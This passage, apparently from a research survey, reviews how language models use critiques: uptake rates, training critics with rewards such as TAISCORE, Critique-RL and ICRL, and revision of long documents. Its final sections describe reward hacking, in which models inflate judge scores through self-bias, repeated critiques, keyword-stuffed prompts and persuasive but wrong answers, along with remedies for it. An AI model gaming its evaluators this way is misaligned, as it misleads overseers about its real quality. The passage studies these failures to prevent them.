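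Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its violations, the highest rate of the nine models, while OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.57%. Some violations can't be corrected because, for instance, exceeding the limit on rounds ends the task. The rates may understate how often models act on a report they can still use.

A model that corrects its mistakes well doesn't necessarily make few of them. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.6 solved 34.2% of the tasks with every rule satisfied in the end, but only 14.8% without breaking a rule along the way. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 24.5% and 18.2%. More than half of Opus 4.6's successes therefore depended on a correction, compared with about a quarter of GPT-5.2's. Extended reasoning sometimes interfered with corrections. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 occasionally changed correct parameters while fixing a tool call.

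A model's score without feedback is a poor guide to how well it will do with feedback. On the coding benchmark HumanEval Pro, Yen and colleagues gave four models five independent attempts at each problem, and their success rates were within 11 points of each other. When the models saw details of the failed tests after each attempt, the gap grew to 52 points. On an instruction-following benchmark, however, feedback narrowed the gap between seven models from 33 points to 7.

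How well a model uses feedback matters when choosing an actor. Yen and colleagues simulated a designer who picks one of the four coding models after trying them on ten problems. When the designer compared the models on five independent attempts, the chosen model later solved 70.8% of new problems with feedback. Comparing them on three attempts with feedback raised this to 96.8% and cost less. Some of the success may come from copying, because test reports can reveal expected outputs, but the designer's real system would have the same reports. Fine-tuning can also change how much an actor benefits from feedback. CGI's actor, for example, gained less from critiques after training on expert runs.

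### Long documents and disputable criticism

The strongest models of 2026 almost always succeed on short, checkable text if they get exact feedback and several rounds to apply it. In longer work, an actor can carry out the feedback and still damage the rest of the output.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. A simulated user asked for one missing piece of content, asked for a formatting change, or just told the agent to reflect and revise. When the user asked for missing content, every agent supplied it at least 90% of the time. But the agents also lost or weakened 16% to 28% of the points their reports had already covered, averaged over the three kinds of request.

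OpenAI's agent, which uses o4-mini, made 93.6% of the requested additions but weakened 29.7% of the existing points, so its reports covered less than before. Even a request to change only the formatting affected 14% to 28% of existing points. Neither more careful prompts nor a separate agent for revisions solved the problem. These agents use models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a test of whether agents carry out feedback on long documents has to check the parts that the feedback didn't mention.

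*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and repairing the fault. It cites a deployment at the company Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of automated review comments. That figure describes the review process, but without further checks it doesn't show that the code improved.

Criticism can also be wrong, and following it then does harm, as it did when Hassell and colleagues gave GPT-5 misleading critiques. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a message that only expresses disagreement, such as "are you sure?", from one that supplies relevant new evidence. An actor should keep a well-founded answer after the first kind and reconsider it after the second. As the paper's title indicates, making a model less likely to give in to pressure can also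 make it worse at accepting evidence.

The uptake tests described here can't detect an actor that follows feedback without judging whether it is right, because the feedback in them was nearly always right. A designer whose critic makes mistakes should also give the actor some critiques known to be wrong and measure how often it rejects them.

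## Training critics on the revisions they produce

The same critique can help one actor and be useless to another, because actors differ in how well they carry out feedback. Anyone who trains a critic therefore has to decide what to reward. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compare three rewards for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the result:

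- The critique-quality reward depends on how good the critique looks. A judge model reads the task, the draft and the critique, but not the revision.
- The outcome-gain reward depends on whether the revision is better than the draft. The judge doesn't see the critique.
- TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score) depends on whether the actor fixed a real weakness that the critique named. The judge sees the task, the draft, the critique and the revision.

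Suppose a user asks for an invitation to a public talk at 6 pm, and the draft leaves out the time. The table shows how the three rewards would apply to three possible critiques.

| Critique | What the actor does | Critique quality | Outcome gain | TAISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening is too formal. | Leaves the opening alone, but notices the missing time and adds it | Low | High | Low |
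| Quote a line from the speaker's latest book that fits the theme of the talk. | Invents a quotation, since it can't look at the book | High | Low | Low |
| The starting time is missing. Add "6 pm". | Adds the time | High | High | High |

The outcome-gain reward credits the comment about the opening with a repair it did not contribute to, and the critique-quality reward gives credit for requesting a quotation, which the actor could not carry out.

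The outcome-gain mistake is less serious if training compares several critiques of the same draft, as Kim and colleagues do. If the actor would have added the time whatever the critic wrote, every critique of that draft gets the same credit for it, and the comparison cancels that credit out. Luck still affects the comparison, but it should average out over many examples. More examples won't fix the critique-quality mistake, because a critic that keeps asking for impossible changes will keep earning the reward.

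### How TAISCORE works

1. The actor, Qwen3-8B, writes a draft.
2. The critic, which starts as another copy of Qwen3-8B, writes four critiques of that draft.
3. The actor revises the draft four times, once with each critique.
4. The judge, the larger open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, gives each revision four diagnostic scores. They cover whether the critique is valid, whether the actor followed it, whether the revision improved the point the critique was about, and whether critique and revision stayed faithful to the task.
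5. The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. The judge chooses this number after writing the diagnostic scores, and no formula combines them.
6. Training makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

For critique i with reward r(i), the size of the push is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the four rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Suppose four critiques earn rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so their normalized scores are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. All four share a draft and an actor, so an easy task or a capable actor doesn't raise one critique's score relative to the others.

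Kim and colleagues train the actor next. The updated critic comments on new drafts, and the actor revises them. The judge compares each revision with its draft without seeing the critique, and the researchers sample 2,000 of the revisions it prefers. They then train the actor with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes each of these revisions more likely relative to its draft. The actor should then write first drafts that are closer to its revisions.

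Kim and colleagues alternate the two updates for three rounds and call this process co-evolution. As the actor improves, it no longer needs some of the advice and can use advice that was once too hard to follow.

### Larger critics wrote better-looking critiques

Before training anything, Kim and colleagues tested whether a larger critic is enough. On 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing requests, they replaced either the critic or the actor with a larger model and kept everything else the same. All scores use a 10-point scale.

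| Change | Critique quality | How far the actor followed the critique | Gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger actor (4 comparisons) | Same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

The judge always rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the actor followed them no better on average, and the writing improved only slightly. It did improve in all five comparisons, so a larger critic may still help a little. The comparison of actors is less informative than it looks, because a larger model would probably improve a small model's draft even without a critique, and the experiment had no control to test this.

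In one task, the actor had to write a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the plot. An 8B critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger part, and the actor did both. A 32B critic proposed reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue all at once. The judge rated this critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the actor carried out only isolated pieces of it, and the score for following the critique was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the 8B critic. In another case, the user asked for a love poem of 12 to 16 lines, the larger critic asked for 12 to 14, and the revised poem had 17. These cases show how the pattern can happen, but Kim and colleagues picked them because they fit it, so they don't show how common it is.

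### Testing the content of the critique

Kim and colleagues had the untrained actor revise the same WritingBench drafts with different feedback, to separate the effect of the critique from that of a second attempt. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback the actor received | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Critique from the TAISCORE critic | +2.78 |
| Critique from the outcome-gain critic | +2.11 |
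| Critique from the critique-quality critic | +1.90 |
| Critique from untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| No critique | +0.97 |
| TAISCORE critique of a different draft | +0.55 |

Revising without a critique accounts for about a third of the gain with the TAISCORE critic. The other 1.8 points depend on the critique matching the draft, since a critique in the same style but written for another draft did worse than no critique. Testing a mismatched critique is a stronger control than most studies of critique include. The untrained 120B critic looks weak, because its advice added only half a point to what the actor gained by revising without a critique.

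The differences between the rewards shrank once the actor had trained on its revisions. With the TAISCORE critic, the actor's WritingBench score rose to 75.96, compared with 75.63 for outcome gain, 75.41 for untrained gpt-oss-120B and 75.18 for critique quality. Co-evolution raised it to 76.72. The TAISCORE critic also beat the other critics on all five measures from two further benchmarks. The reported error ranges come from generating text three times with one trained model per method. They don't show how much the score would vary if training were repeated, so the 0.33-point lead over outcome gain could be due to chance. Outcome gain is a coarser reward, with only three possible values. If all four revisions beat the draft, all four critiques get the same reward and the critic learns nothing from them.

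A critic worked best with the actor whose revisions it was trained on. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic, each on revisions by a different actor, and used each separately to train Qwen3-8B. The score reached 75.96 with the critic trained on Qwen3-8B's own revisions, 75.08 with the one trained on Qwen3-4B's and 74.62 with the one trained on Llama-3.2-3B's. The two mismatched critics did worse than the untrained 120B model, so a team that changes its actor may lose the benefit of training the critic.

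Three students compared outputs for 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written each output. The table gives the majority choice and leaves out prompts without a majority.

| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor trained with TAISCORE, or untrained actor | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| Actor trained with TAISCORE, or with gpt-oss-120B as critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
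| TAISCORE with co-evolution, or without | 36 | 8 | 5 |

These preferences are the best evidence that the training improved the writing as well as the scores. But the students never compared the TAISCORE critic with the outcome-gain or critique-quality critics, so the only evidence that TAISCORE is the best of the three rewards comes from model judges.

The rewards also come from a single judge. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the same revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges agreed on a best revision for 89.5% of the prompts, counting ties generously. Of the pairs that both judges ranked, they put 77.9% in the same order. The rewards therefore don't just reflect the preferences of one model, though the two models may share a bias.

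### Judging a critique without seeing the revision

*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) also found that a strong model's judgment of a critique does not reliably predict how much the critique helps. GPT-5.1 wrote eight comments on each aspect of a student's essay, then picked the best and the worst. Two very small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, revised the essays in place of students. The comments GPT-5.1 picked as best did not consistently produce larger gains than the ones it picked as worst.

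FeedEval replaces GPT-5.1 as judge with three fine-tuned 3B models. The first checks specificity (how much of the feedback refers to the essay, and how much of the essay the feedback covers), the second whether the student could act on the feedback, and the third whether it fits the scoring rubric. The comments FeedEval rated highest led to consistently larger gains than those it rated lowest. In a separate test, education experts preferred the essays revised with the highly rated comments 70.3% of the time. FeedEval agreed with experts about which of two comments was more helpful in 86.4% of cases, compared with 61.5% for GPT-5.1.

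FeedEval's result complicates the argument for TAISCORE, because FeedEval rates feedback without using the revision. A judge trained on the right criteria can apparently predict from the feedback alone which comments will help. The test was easy, though, because it compared the best of eight comments with the worst. Chu and colleagues also used FeedEval only to select feedback. Using it to train a critic would have been more likely to expose its weaknesses.

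### Rewarding the verdict as well as the improvement

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can reward a critic without a judge model. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CTRL, which rewards a critic according to whether the revised code passes when run. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a problem with rewarding only the result.

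They trained critics on school maths problems with several such rewards. When the reward was a correct revised answer, or the change in correctness, the critic became too cautious. The actor broke fewer right answers but didn't repair many more wrong ones. When the reward was 1 for a repaired answer and 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, the critic became too aggressive and kept putting right answers at risk. In the accuracy formula, each reward improved either t or f at the expense of the other, because none of them directly rewarded telling right answers from wrong ones.

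Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict on the answer is correct. In the second, it also earns a reward when the actor's revised answer is correct, while a penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage. The actor stays fixed in both stages. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-7B as both actor and critic.

| Critic | MATH (%) | School maths (%) | AQuA (%) | Correct verdicts on MATH (%) |
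|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 | – |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 | 67.59 |
| CTRL | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 | 71.42 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 | 85.20 |

Both stages helped. With a smaller 3B model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second.

Xi and colleagues don't test a second attempt without a critique, and one of their results suggests that this comparison would have mattered. On a set of university-level problems, a reasoning model solved 21.6% alone and 29.8% with the fine-tuned critic, even though that critic's verdicts were correct only 24% of the time. Critique-RL's verdicts were correct 51% of the time, but it raised final accuracy by only another 0.6 points. Most of the improvement on these problems probably came from trying again. The evidence for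 Critique-RL is better on MATH. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B actor directly with reinforcement learning and took a majority vote over three of its answers, which uses about as much computation as an answer, a critique and a revision. It scored 52.39%, six points below Critique-RL.

A related method, *ReCrit* (2026), trains the model that responds to the criticism. It bases the reward on how correctness changes between the first answer and the answer after criticism, so that correcting an error counts differently from giving up a right answer under pressure.

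### Keeping the improvement when the critique is gone

An actor that succeeds with a critique may fail on the same task without one. In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to preserve the improvement when the critique is removed. One model plays both actor and critic, with different prompts. When an attempt fails, the critic critiques it and the actor tries again. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the new attempt succeeds. Otherwise, its reward is the change in the task score.

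The actor then trains on its successful revisions with the critique removed from the prompt. This could teach it to imitate steps that only made sense with the critique in view. ICRL therefore multiplies the training signal for each token by a weight:

w = (probability of the token without the critique) / (its probability with the critique)

A critique such as "pick up the thermometer" might raise the probability of the matching token from 8% to 80%. In that case, w is 0.1 and the actor learns little from that token. If the critique raises another token's probability only from 45% to 50%, w is 0.9 and that token keeps nearly all of its training signal. A cap limits weights that are much larger than 1.

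ICRL gives the least weight to the steps that depend most on the critique, a deliberately cautious design. Critique-GRPO does nearly the opposite, giving extra weight to correct revisions that the model would rarely write. Early in ICRL's training, the weights are mostly below 1. They rise later, which Lin and colleagues interpret as the actor absorbing the corrections.

With Qwen3-8B and no critique at test time, ICRL averaged 57.8% on agent tasks, compared with 56.6% for Critique-GRPO and 52.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques. On maths, the averages were 75.3%, 73.3% and 68.3% respectively. Removing ICRL's weighting of revisions lowered its overall average from 69.8% to 67.8%. Most of ICRL's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from training on critique-guided revisions, and a smaller part from how it weights them.

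The trained critic also learned to write short comments. Lin and colleagues kept the trained actor and changed only the critic. On ALFWorld's household tasks, success rose from 90.5% to 95.0% with ICRL's trained critic, whose comments averaged 57 tokens, and to 94.5% with Qwen3-32B, whose comments averaged 527. On the simulated shop, the larger critic did slightly better (80.0% against 78.5%). The test didn't include a retry without a critique, so we can't tell how much the critiques contributed.

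### When the score rises but quality doesn't

A system that learns from a judge's scores may learn to get higher scores without doing the task better. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen even without training, if the same model writes the output, comments on it and scores it.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured self-bias, the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score, as six models refined their outputs over several rounds. In one example, GPT-4's first translation of a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that no longer have diabetes included the phrase "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". A human rater and GPT-4 both scored it −11, where 0 is perfect. After two revisions, the translation still said "rats" and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now scored it 0. Over ten rounds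 on 50 Yoruba sentences, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale.

Part of this growth comes from selection. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the last version, so the model's scores could only go up. The translations did improve when feedback came instead from a system that could see a reference translation, even though it reported only the location and severity of each error.

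In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found the same divergence in essay editing. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge for five rounds. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, which stalled and then fell in the last round. When a fresh copy of the judge saw only one essay at a time, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. A simple way for an agent designer to reduce the problem is therefore to hide the editing history from the judge.

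TAISCORE avoids this problem because its judge is a different model from the actor and scores one revision at a time. But training gives a model more opportunity to exploit a judge's flaws than a few rounds of editing do. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for critiques that resembled human ones. At first the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. A stricter measure led it to repeat identical critiques. In both cases the reward went up while the results that mattered got worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar case in which an optimiser identified keywords the judge favoured and edited the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard paragraph full of them.

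Requiring several judges to agree can still let many wrong answers through. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school maths problems using its own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Even when judges from all three families had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. When it could reason, about 84% of its answers were right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 percentage points because there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

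Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it considers the one it has to assess. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, and using the stricter verdict as the reward prevented the problem during training. The remedy relies on maths problems having one right answer to compare with, so it doesn't carry over to tasks like judging short stories, which TAISCORE was built for.

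Judges that reason before scoring may work better on open-ended tasks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking with judges that didn't reason, while models trained with reasoning judges scored increasingly well with a stronger judge not used in training. But according to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), these models did so partly by writing text that fools judges. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120B, also supplies TAISCORE's rewards.

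Another remedy is to set the critic against the actor. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. In a second version, a critic argued against each solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solution lost. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Staying near the peak matters more than the higher peak, because a team without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

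In TAISCORE, by contrast, the critic scores well when the judge rates the revision highly, so it gains nothing by exposing a revision that only looks better. An adversarial critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs, Kenton and colleagues' critic won almost every argument by writing very long critiques, because the judge favoured longer text. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

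Whatever the remedy, researchers need to check the judge on the outputs that training produces. *EvoRS* (2026) notes that a judge can be accurate on a fixed test set and still become unreliable as the model it scores changes. Kim and colleagues compared the judge with Claude Opus 4.8 on critiques and revisions from Qwen3-8B, not from the critics and actors they had trained. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the two judges would still agree after three rounds of co-evolution, or whether people would agree with either judge about which critiques had helped.
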